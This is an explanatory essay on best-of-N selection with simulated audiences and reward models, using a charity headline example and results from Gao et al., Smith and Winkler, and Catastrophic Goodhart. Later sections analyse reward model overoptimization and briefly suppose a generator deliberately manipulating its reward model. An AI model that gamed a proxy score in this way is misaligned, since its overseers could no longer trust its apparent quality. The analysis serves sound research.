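# Best-of-N selection with simulated audiences, and how it departs from real human response

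## Choosing among generated messages with a simulated audience

Best-of-N selection is a way to get a better text from a language model by having it write N candidates, scoring each one, and keeping the highest-scoring one. The scorer is often a simulated audience, meaning a language model prompted to respond as the intended readers, users or customers would. Marketers call this a synthetic audience or synthetic customers, and social scientists who use model answers in place of survey answers call that practice silicon sampling.

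People use simulated audiences because real ones are slow and expensive to consult. A simulated score is a prediction of how people will respond, and some predictions are wrong. These errors matter little for a headline picked at random, because its score is as likely to be too high as too low. But a headline picked for its high score may have come top either because readers will like it or because the model overrated it, and the chance that at least one headline is overrated grows with N.

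### One appeal, a thousand headlines

Suppose a charity is about to email its supporters an appeal for flood relief and wants a headline that will get them to click through to the donation page.

The generator is a language model that takes a brief and writes one headline. The brief contains the facts of the appeal, a length limit, and perhaps a few headlines from earlier years. The staff run the same brief 1,000 times, with the model's randomness switched on so that the wording varies, which gives them 1,000 candidates.

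Next comes the simulated audience, which in this case is a persona panel, meaning that each judge gets a description of a different person. One prompt describes a retired teacher who gives every month, another a student who has never given to anyone. The underlying model is the same throughout. Each prompt holds a persona, a headline and a question, and each answer is a number. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, tested a panel of just this sort on news headlines. It had ten fixed personas, and the prompt asked for a "click intent" between 0 and 1. Each persona scored each headline three times, because the model's answers differ from one draw to the next, and the mean of the thirty numbers was the headline's score. The charity would need 30,000 such numbers. (Maiorano's panel ranked headlines worse than thirty draws from a single "generic reader" prompt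 did, so nobody should assume that personas help.)

The selection rule takes 1,000 simulated scores and returns the headline with the highest. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026), a paper on simulating how people use software, describes two ways to present candidates to the judge. In one, the judge reads all the candidates in a single prompt and returns the index of its pick. In the other, the judge scores each candidate alone against a fixed rubric, and code picks the maximum. Scoring candidates alone avoids order effects, in which the candidates the judge reads early affect how it judges the rest. Comparing a few candidates side by side is still common. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models competing for audiences, each of twenty personas read two rival messages, wrote down thoughts on both and then chose one. A thousand headlines in one prompt would be unwieldy,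 so the charity scores them one at a time.

Finally, the charity runs an A/B test on real readers. It randomly assigns supporters to receive either the selected headline or a comparison headline, then compares how often each group clicks. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the headline. If the comparison headline is drawn at random from the same 1,000, the test measures what the selection added. If the charity's own fundraiser wrote it, the test measures the generator and the selection together, so the selected headline could win even if the simulated audience contributed nothing.

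Testing all 1,000 headlines directly on supporters, without a simulation, would produce too few clicks per headline to compare them. News publishers routinely run live tests, but with far fewer headlines. *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement*, a page from Chartbeat, which sells the tools, describes showing live audiences two or more headlines for the same story and using click data to pick a winner. *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, an interview study of newsrooms, reports up to a dozen headlines per article. Low click rates explain the limit. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used an archive of tests from a news site where the median headline drew clicks from about 1% of the people who saw it. At that rate, if the charity split 50,000 supporters among 1,000 headlines, each headline would reach 50 people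 and get half a click on average. Split between two headlines, the same list would yield about 250 clicks each, which is enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

### What the judge has learned from

Simulated judges all take in text and return a score, but they differ in the human evidence behind that score. The three main kinds are a prompted model, a model trained on people's stated preferences, and a model trained on people's behaviour.

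A prompted model has had no special training for the job, so its response to the charity's headlines depends on its general training and the prompt. The prompt can describe the audience briefly or in detail. *Synthetic audiences and personas in the newsroom* (Waddel and Swanson, 2025), a slide deck for news publishers, ranks personas by fidelity, from those based on basic demographics, to those using a publisher's own audience data, to those built from interviews with real people. Trade use of the word "trained" can blur the distinction between prompted and specially trained models. An explainer in Digiday, which covers media and marketing, defines a synthetic audience as a panel "trained on human behavior data", usually customer records or surveys. If those records are only used to describe the persona, the model is still a prompted model.

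Training on stated preferences produces what machine-learning researchers call a reward model. People read two texts and mark the one they prefer, and the model learns to give the preferred text a higher number. The usual recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to choices by a simple formula. If texts A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

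1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A one-point lead in a reward model's score means a 73% chance of being preferred. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so the score has no natural zero and cannot be read as a click rate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) lists earlier uses of these models, including training systems to summarise, answer questions and act as general assistants. Best-of-N is one of the two standard ways to use a reward model. The other, reinforcement learning, changes the generator so that it writes high-scoring text more often.

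A model trained on behaviour learns from what people did rather than from their answers to questions. The best-documented case is Meta's. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of old Facebook ads in which the advertiser had changed the text but kept the image and targeting the same. They marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as preferred, then trained a reward model on the pairs in the usual way. They also tried the more obvious approach of training the model to predict each ad's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at telling which of two similar texts would do better, and the researchers judged that ordering mattered most.

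Jung and An call a model "grounded" if it draws on results from past tests, and "asked" if it has only been given a prompt. On pairs of headlines from past tests, the same small model picked the headline that got more clicks 53.7% of the time when asked and 86.5% when grounded. Grounding requires a stock of past tests on a similar audience, which Meta has but a small charity usually lacks.

### Who selects this way

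*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026), by the Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero, gives the fullest statement of the motive for using a simulated audience. A live experiment takes engineering work, weeks of waiting and real customers, some of whom see the worse version. With a good enough simulator, a team could vet dozens of candidates in simulation and save the live traffic for the few most promising. In their setup, a judge is given a persona (say, a 35-year-old frequent shopper who likes electronics) and the text of a banner, is asked whether this user clicks, and returns a one or a zero. Hut and Masoero checked the idea against 67 past marketing tests and concluded that their uncalibrated simulator was not yet useful for launch decisions.

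According to Bain's *Synthetic customers earn their stripes*, the retailer Target tries promotions on synthetic audiences before testing them live on its websites, and US Bank tests messages on them before a launch. Bain is a consultancy that writes approvingly of the trend, so its report is decent evidence that companies do this but weak evidence that it works.

Meta used its click-trained judge somewhat differently, training an ad-writing model, AdLlama, to score well with the judge and then letting advertisers pick from its suggestions. In a ten-week A/B test on 34,849 American advertisers in early 2024, those with AdLlama had click-through rates 6.7% higher than those whose model had only been trained to imitate good ads. Jiang and colleagues also had to add a length penalty, because without one the model began to write ads that were too long.

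Digiday's *News UK turns The Times’ first-party data into synthetic audiences for advertisers* describes a tool that News UK built on data from its newspaper The Times. News UK feeds subscriber behaviour, reader panels and industry figures into a platform called Electric Twin, which generates simulated versions of the paper's main audience segments. Advertisers can then test messages and formats on these segments within seconds. Waddel and Swanson suggest that newsrooms use simulated audiences for everyday headline testing and regularly check them against actual data.

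Political campaigns use simulated audiences too. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists use Aaru, a company whose software builds a pool of AI agents to resemble an area's voters. Campaigns can poll these agents or use them to predict how voters will respond to an advertisement. Consultants seem comfortable with the general idea. In a March 2026 survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, reported in AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 80% called it ethical to test and optimise digital ads with machine learning trained on past campaign data. However, that question was about models trained on behaviour, not AI agents prompted to act as voters. Porter (2026), who works in the industry, objects in *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* that a synthetic respondent's answer is a model's prediction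 about a voter rather than an answer a voter gave.

AI developers have used reward models to train assistants for years. Simulated users with personas are newer, and the clearest example found so far uses them more to compare assistants than to train them. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of assistants fine-tuned to individual users, a model receives one person's demographic background and preferences, reads conversations with four assistants and ranks them from best to worst. The simulated user also writes the human side of the conversations, so any quirk in how it imitates people can affect both what the assistants respond to and how they are ranked.

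These accounts rarely report N, the number of messages tried. A campaign that tests three slogans on a simulated panel and a charity that tests a thousand headlines use the same method, but the charity relies far more on its simulator.

### What the evidence has to answer

Whether the charity should trust its panel depends on whether the simulator matches the averages of real response, whether it ranks candidates correctly, and whether that ranking holds among the few extreme candidates that selection picks out. People often assume that a simulator that does well on one of these also does well on the others, but it may not.

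A simulated panel can match the average click rate, which is what most people mean when they call a simulator accurate, and still fail to identify the best headline. If 1% of supporters click on a typical headline, the panel's predictions could also average 1% while ranking the headlines no better than chance. Conversely, a panel with a mean "click intent" of 0.6 greatly overestimates click rates, but it might still rank every headline correctly, in which case the charity would send the right one. Correcting the scale, which is called calibration, lets the charity estimate how many clicks to expect, but it cannot change which headline scores highest as long as it keeps the scores in the same order.

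Ranking is closer to what the charity needs, but a ranking can be good overall and wrong at the top. Suppose the panel orders 995 of the thousand headlines perfectly but badly overrates the other five, perhaps because they share a phrase about a closing deadline that simulated supporters respond to strongly and real supporters have learned to ignore. The correlation between simulated score and real response across all the headlines would barely fall, but the top-scoring headline would be one of the five. A small check would probably miss the problem, since a random sample of twenty headlines would include none of the five about nine times in ten.

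Very few studies examine the top-ranked messages separately. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) does so for messages meant to help people stop smoking. Its simulated judges are "digital twins", each modelled on a particular participant, and the best of them matched a person's exact rating on a five-point scale between 45% and 49% of the time. The study also compared the top 5, 10 or up to 25 messages by simulated rating with the top messages by human rating and with a random draw. The size of the selection matters because errors in the simulated ratings can outgrow the gains from selecting. When Gao and colleagues selected ever harder against a reward model, the score that stood in for true human preference rose at first and later fell.

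All three questions also depend on what counts as the real response. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) discusses a study by Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs in which simulated shoppers reached about 90% of the reliability of human survey answers. The human answers came from 9,300 people rating how willing they would be to buy a product, so the 90% measures agreement with surveys rather than actual purchases.

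Clicks are at least behaviour, but they too are an imperfect measure of what readers want. Jung and An point out that readers may dislike click-bait and still click it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used click-through rate as a proxy for purchases, which they would have preferred to use but which are so rare that the data are far noisier. The charity has the same problem, since a headline implying that a supporter's last donation had gone astray would probably get a great many clicks and win an A/B test that counted them.

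## What taking the highest of N imperfect scores does

Suppose clicks are what the charity wants. How many more it gets by using its thousand simulated scores depends on N and on how the panel's errors are distributed. Normally distributed errors are the easiest to analyse, and with them a larger N always helps, though by less and less. Other kinds of error can cancel the gain or turn it into a loss.

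### Normal errors

Write each headline's simulated score as its real response plus an error:

S = V + X

V is the click rate the headline would really get, and X is the amount by which the panel overrates it (a negative X means the panel underrates it). Assume that V and X both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, that X averages zero, and that the two are independent, so that the panel is no more likely to overrate a good headline than a bad one. The panel's quality then comes down to ρ, the correlation between S and V across the candidates. Its square is the share of the variation in simulated scores that comes from real differences between headlines:

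ρ² = var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

The other ingredient is e(N), the average height of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations above the mean. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, compute it from the integral

e(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of a draw at x, and Φ(x)^(N−1) is the chance that the other N − 1 draws all fall below x. The factor N accounts for the fact that any of the draws could be the largest. The integral has no neat solution, but a computer can evaluate it easily. The same values work for any normal distribution if, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, you multiply them by its standard deviation and add its mean.

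The winning headline's simulated score is, on average, e(N) standard deviations above the mean. That score is the sum of real response and error, which are independent and normal, so the lead divides between them, on average, in proportion to their variances. Real response accounts for a fraction ρ² of the lead, and error accounts for the rest. The standard deviation of real responses is ρ times that of simulated scores, so a lead of ρ²·e(N) standard deviations of simulated score is a lead of ρ·e(N) standard deviations of real response.

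| N | e(N) | Winner's real response, ρ = 0.3 | Winner's real response, ρ = 0.6 | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 2.31 | 4.29 |

Suppose the charity's headlines have real click rates averaging 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If ρ is 0.3, the highest-scoring of 1,000 headlines has an average predicted click rate of 2.08% and an average real one of 1.10%. Sent to all 50,000 supporters, it would get about 549 clicks, compared with 500 for a random headline and the 1,040 the panel predicted. If ρ is 0.6, the predicted rate falls to 1.54% and the real rate rises to 1.19%. A perfect panel would have found a headline with a click rate of about 1.32%.

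In this model, the share of the lead that is error, 1 − ρ², does not depend on N. It is 91% when ρ is 0.3 and 64% when ρ is 0.6, whether the charity picks the better of two headlines or the best of 10,000. Selection therefore rewards the panel's mistakes even when N is 2, not only beyond some larger N.

The absolute gap between predicted and real clicks grows with N. With ρ at 0.3, going from 1,000 headlines to 10,000 would raise predicted clicks by about 100 and real clicks by about nine.

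Both grow slowly because the normal distribution thins out quickly. The chance of a draw above x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), and the largest of N draws is near the x where that chance is 1/N, which gives x ≈ √(2 ln N). This formula shows the shape of the growth but is poor for calculation. DasGupta and colleagues show that it is still too high at a billion draws (6.44 against a true value of 6.09), and they want people to stop using it unless N is "fantastically large". They recommend instead the value that a single draw has a 0.56/N chance of exceeding, which is within about 0.01 of the true value at N = 10,000.

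Improving the judge helps far more than enlarging the pool. With ρ at 0.6, the best of 23 headlines does as well as the best of 10,000 with ρ at 0.3. Doubling ρ doubles the gain at every N, whereas each tenfold increase in N means generating and scoring ten times as many headlines and adds less than the one before.

But ρ depends on the pool of headlines as well as the panel. If the charity's 1,000 headlines all come from one brief, they may differ much less in real appeal than headlines written by different people for different campaigns, while the panel's errors stay just as large. A panel with a correlation of 0.6 on a varied pool would have a correlation of only 0.35 on a pool with half the spread in real appeal. Most values of ρ so far have been measured on varied headlines, so they may overstate how well a panel can choose among near-copies.

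*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no selection method can escape this slow growth, at least if real responses are normally distributed. The paper measures selection by its KL divergence, which is how far, in nats, selection moves the output from what the generator would otherwise have written. With a divergence of K, no method can raise the average real response by more than √(2K) standard deviations. The usual formula for best-of-N is K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and a ceiling of 3.44 standard deviations. Taking the best of 1,000 with a perfect judge gives 3.24, which is already close to that ceiling. The paper also derives a second ceiling for judges trained on human comparisons. It grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so past some point a larger N doesn't help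 without more human data.

In the normal model, real response never falls as N grows, as long as ρ is above zero. A charity with a weak panel would waste money on extra headlines, but it would not choose a worse headline as a result.

### Why the winner disappoints

Although selection helps in this model, the charity would still be disappointed to receive 549 clicks after being promised 1,040. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. The panel in the example is unbiased in the usual sense, since its predictions for all headlines with a real click rate of 1.1% average 1.1%. But the charity needs to know the average real click rate of headlines that the panel puts at 2.08%. Few headlines are close to that good, so most headlines with that score got it because the panel overestimated them.

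In the simplest case, three options have equal value, and their scores are unbiased estimates with an error of one standard deviation. The highest score will exceed the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, which is e(3). With 30 options, the average gap is about two standard deviations.

The curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the best one often wins on merit. But it weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction replaced a column of figures that came from a faulty simulation. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation of error apart, the best option wins 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed. When they are three standard deviations apart, the best option wins 98% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.07. Disappointment is greatest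 when the options are nearly the same, as in a pool of near-identical headlines.

Even experts often make this mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines it using the case of refugee matching. Researchers fit a model to data, use it to choose a policy, and then use the same model to estimate the policy's benefit, which makes their estimates too optimistic. A charity makes the same mistake when it quotes the winning headline's simulated score as its forecast. Scoring the winner again with fresh draws from the panel would help only a little, because it removes the error that varies from draw to draw but not the errors the model makes every time.

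Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about the real response and combine it with what was known beforehand. In the normal case this means pulling each score towards the mean:

corrected score = mean + ρ² × (score − mean)

With ρ at 0.3, the winner's lead of 1.08 percentage points shrinks to 0.10, and the forecast of 2.08% becomes 1.10%, which is right on average. This calculation is easy once ρ² is known. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a second paper a year later with much of the same content. But no analysis can determine ρ² from the simulated scores alone. A wide spread of scores could mean that the headlines differ a lot or that the panel errs a lot, and only real responses to some of the headlines can show which.

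Shrinking all the scores by the same factor corrects the forecast but, like any calibration that preserves their order, doesn't change which headline the charity sends.

Shrinkage can change the choice when the panel is more reliable about some headlines than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Five of those labels came out above 50, the highest at 60. Someone who knew how noisy the labels were would take the box marked 50. Similarly, a plain headline with a fairly high score might be a better choice than an odd one with a very high score, if the charity has evidence that the panel judges plain headlines more accurately. Shrinking the two scores by different amounts requires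 knowing ρ² for each kind of headline, and therefore more human data.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Under the normal model, enormous errors almost never happen. They are still rare but much more likely under a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed quantity.

Heavy-tailed errors can wipe out the benefit of selection entirely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for the rule of accepting any candidate whose score is above a threshold t. They require four things:

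- The error X and the real response V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: for two independent errors, Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows. In other words, when two errors add up to something huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge.
- V has a much lighter tail than X: for some p greater than 1, tᵖ · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) approaches zero as t grows.

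Under these conditions, as the threshold rises, the average real response of the accepted candidates returns to the average of the whole pool. The theorem also applies to best-of-N. The winner is in effect a random draw from the candidates that would beat the runner-up's score, so that score acts as the threshold, and with errors like these it rises without limit as N grows.

A toy case shows why this happens. Suppose half the headlines are good, with V = +1, and half are poor, with V = −1, and the panel's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x ≥ 1. To score above 3, a good headline needs an error above 2 (probability 1/8), and a poor one needs an error above 4 (probability 1/64). About one headline in 14 scores above 3, and among these, good headlines outnumber poor ones eight to one. Only about one in 940 scores above 10. To do so, a good headline needs an error above 9 (probability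 1/729) and a poor one needs an error above 11 (probability 1/1,331), so 65% of the headlines selected are good. At a threshold of 100, the share falls to 51.5%. Good headlines always have a two-point advantage, but it matters less at higher thresholds because the errors that good and poor headlines need become almost equally likely.

With normal errors, the same two points matter more as the bar rises, because the chance of an error falls ever more steeply as the error gets larger. Kwa and colleagues have a matching theorem for this case. If the error X is independent of V, V has no upper limit, and the error's tail is so light that Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, then selecting hard enough raises the average real response as high as you like.

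El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which doing so harms the goal. The theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* concerns the weak form, since the charity would end up with an average headline rather than a bad one.

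The errors of real judges are probably not heavy-tailed, though the evidence is limited. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two open reward models, and also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were mostly close to normal, although Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched directly for strings that Starling would score very highly and found only modest scores. But they tested scores rather than errors, which nobody can observe without knowing the true values, and a sample of 16,000 is too small to show much about one-in-a-million texts.

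Many prompted judges cannot have heavy-tailed errors because their scores are bounded. A "click intent" between 0 and 1 can be wrong by at most 1. But bounded scores also mean that many headlines in a large pool may score at or near the maximum, where the panel's scores can no longer distinguish between them.

Selection can still fail when errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge that scores very good and very bad candidates exactly right but is noisy about those within one standard deviation of the average, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. This judge is unbiased at every level of real response, and its errors are normal. An average candidate can score 6 through a lucky error, but an excellent one scores 6 only if it really is that good, which is true of about one text in a billion. Hard selection therefore picks from the noisy middle group, and however large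 N grows, the winner ends up no more than one standard deviation better than average. The independence assumption fails because the size of the error depends on the real response.

The same assumption may explain why true quality fell when Gao and colleagues used small reward models to pick the highest-scoring of many texts. Light-tailed, independent errors cannot produce a fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the texts those models overrated most were also worse than average. They say it may instead be that Gao's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open models Kwa's group tested do not.

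### A rare flaw

Even a little dependence can do real damage. Suppose one headline in 1,000 contains an invented deadline. The panel scores invented deadlines so highly that any headline with one beats every headline without one. Real supporters find them off-putting, and their response to such a headline is two standard deviations below average. On all other headlines the panel is good, with normal errors and ρ at 0.6.

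The chance that a pool of N headlines contains at least one invented deadline is 1 − 0.999^N. If it contains none, the winner's expected real response is 0.6 · e(N), as before. If it contains at least one, the winner's real response is −2.

| N | Chance that the pool contains the flaw | Winner's real response without the flaw | Winner's real response allowing for the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
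| 100 | 10% | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.94 | −0.55 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.31 | −2.00 |

At N = 10 the flaw hardly matters. The expected response peaks at around 65 headlines, and by about 660 the charity would do better to pick a headline at random. At 10,000 it is almost certain to send one of the worst headlines in the pool. The winner's simulated score keeps rising as N grows, so the staff would see no sign of the problem in the panel's output.

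A small check against real responses would probably miss the flaw, just as it would miss the five overrated headlines described earlier. A random sample would need about 3,000 headlines to have a 95% chance of including one with an invented deadline. A charity that was pleased with the method after trying it with ten headlines would have learned almost nothing about what happens with 10,000.

Invented deadlines can dominate the selected headlines even if the panel overrates them less. If the panel adds a fixed bonus to their scores and its errors are otherwise normally distributed, they make up a larger share of each higher band of scores, so a smaller bonus only delays the problem until a larger N. The damage also grows with the number of such flaws. Ten different flaws, each found in one headline in 10,000, would together do as much harm as this one and be harder to spot. Adding more judges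 who share an error does not remove it.

### Types of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a measure fails when it is optimized into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The normal model is an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional type. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, which they say "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on problems in the theory of rational agents, calls this type the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule deals with it. Both are right, since shrinkage corrects the forecast for the winner but doesn't recover the headlines that the panel wrongly passed over. Independent heavy-tailed errors cause the same type of problem, through selection for noise, but Manheim and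 Garrabrant's simple model has normal noise, so the gain never disappears in it.

The invented deadline is an example of the extremal type, in which selection reaches scores where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary scores, a higher score means more clicks, but the very highest score goes to a headline with an invented deadline. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. They distinguish it from a model that is too simple, such as a panel that learns from mildly urgent headlines that urgency attracts clicks and applies the same rule to extremely urgent ones. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change is sharp. Shrinkage based on typical headlines would not help, because the invented deadline would still rank first.

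Causal failures come from acting on something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Suppose the charity's past headlines did better when they named a town, but only because the charity names a town when the disaster is already in the news. A panel that had learned this pattern would favour headlines with town names, even though the names would bring no extra clicks. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long, and they expect selecting by its scores to look much like the regressional case. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve "causal" for cases where someone intervenes. The charity's staff would be intervening if they rewrote the brief to require a town in every headline, which would raise every simulated score but leave clicks unchanged.

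In the adversarial type, someone else exploits the measure. If the charity bought its headlines from an agency that was paid for each one selected and could query the same panel, the agency might put an invented deadline in every headline it sent. A flaw that had appeared by accident in one headline in 1,000 would then be in all of them, and keeping N small would give no protection. A generator could in principle exploit the measure by itself. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their results might not apply to models that could.

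## Best-of-N against reward models

Plotting real response against N requires true scores for thousands of candidates on many tasks, and collecting that many judgements from people would be very expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used scores from a second model instead. The method originated with their experiment, and later work with much larger models follows its design.

### A model in place of people

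Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. This is the gold model, and its score is the gold reward. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then used these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A proxy stands in for the gold model, as the charity's panel stands in for its supporters. The researchers held back 10% of the 100,000 labelled pairs to check how well the proxies had learned.

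For each instruction, the generator wrote many answers, the proxy selected the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer. To avoid a separate run for each N, the researchers scored one large pool of answers and averaged the result over all its subsets of size N. They also rescaled the scores so that a random answer has an average gold reward of zero and gold rewards have a standard deviation of one.

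Averaged over many instructions, gold reward rose with N, peaked and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Results for single instructions are far more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy selected "A sponge" when N was 10, an answer with a gold reward of 0.48. With N anywhere from 100 to 1,000, it selected an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, and the gold model scored at −0.34. At 30,000, it selected an answer about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model is evidently imperfect on riddles too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

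Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going over the same 2,000 four times barely did. The larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, wrote better answers before selection and gained less from it. However, its gold reward peaked at almost the same strength of selection as the smaller generator's, and the proxy overrated its winners by almost the same amount. The researchers compared only two generators, but the results suggest that a better headline writer would improve a charity's headlines without protecting it from its panel's mistakes.

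### How hard selection pushes

Gao and colleagues measure the strength of selection by KL divergence, using the formula that the previous section quoted:

KL(N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

To derive the KL divergence, let u be the share of the generator's output that scores lower than a given headline. For a headline picked at random, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. For the winner of N, the density is N·u^(N−1), which makes values near 1 more likely. The KL divergence is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first, which is ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

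The calculation doesn't depend on how good the judge is. A charity that always sent the headline that came last alphabetically would shift its output as far, in nats, as one that always sent the best headline.

The calculation assumes that the N candidates are different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a generator with two equally likely outputs. As N grows, best-of-N returns the better one nearly every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely, which holds if N² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1.

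Long answers to open questions usually repeat very rarely, but short headlines written from one brief may repeat more often. If the charity's generator could produce only 200 headlines, all equally likely, the true divergence could not exceed ln 200, or 5.3 nats, even with N at 10,000, where the formula gives 8.2. Ties also limit the divergence. If the panel gives its top score to 5% of headlines and the charity picks among those at random, the divergence cannot exceed ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and it nearly reaches that limit by the hundredth headline. Generating more headlines after that costs money without making the result better or worse.

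Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of N candidates can beat a fresh random candidate at most N/(N + 1) of the time when the same judge scores both. When the scores are distinct, the win rate is very close to that limit. If a vendor reports that the chosen headline won 99.9% of simulated comparisons, that figure therefore reflects only the number of candidates, which was 1,000.

### The rise, the peak and the fall

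With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that gold reward under best-of-N follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

α is the rate at which gold reward climbs at first, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. They chose this formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the results beyond N = 1,000 well. This is the best reason to take it seriously, since few curves fitted to machine-learning experiments are tested this way.

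The peak is where the slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero:

d* = α/(2β)

Gold reward at the peak is α²/(4β). Once N is above ten or so, KL is close to ln N − 1, so the matching number of candidates is

N* ≈ exp(1 + d*²)

With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, d* is 2.5, the KL divergence at the peak is 6.25 nats, and N* is about 1,400. The table shows the whole curve, with a second column for a judge whose β is twice as large.

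| N | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward, α = 1, β = 0.2 (invented) | Gold reward, α = 1, β = 0.4 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 | −0.42 |

When β is 0.2, the curve is very flat near its peak. Stopping at 100 candidates loses 6% of the maximum gain, and continuing to 10,000 loses 2%. When β is 0.4, the gain peaks at about 12 candidates, and almost all of it is gone by 1,000.

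The peak moves this much because N* depends on the exponential of (α/β)². A 10% error in β in either direction puts the peak near 480 candidates (β = 0.22) or near 6,100 (β = 0.18). Rough estimates of α and β are therefore too imprecise for calculating the best N for a new judge. It is easier to tell whether the curve is still rising at the N in use.

The α term is close to what normal errors produce. In the normal model, the gain grows roughly as the square root of ln N, which is nearly a straight line when plotted against d. The normal model has no β term. Gao and colleagues attribute this term mainly to extremal failures: harder selection brings in answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores for those answers are less reliable. In their data, β falls smoothly as proxies get larger, which they interpret as larger models being more robust. They attribute the rest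 of the gap to regressional failures, because α is lower than the slope of the proxy's own score.

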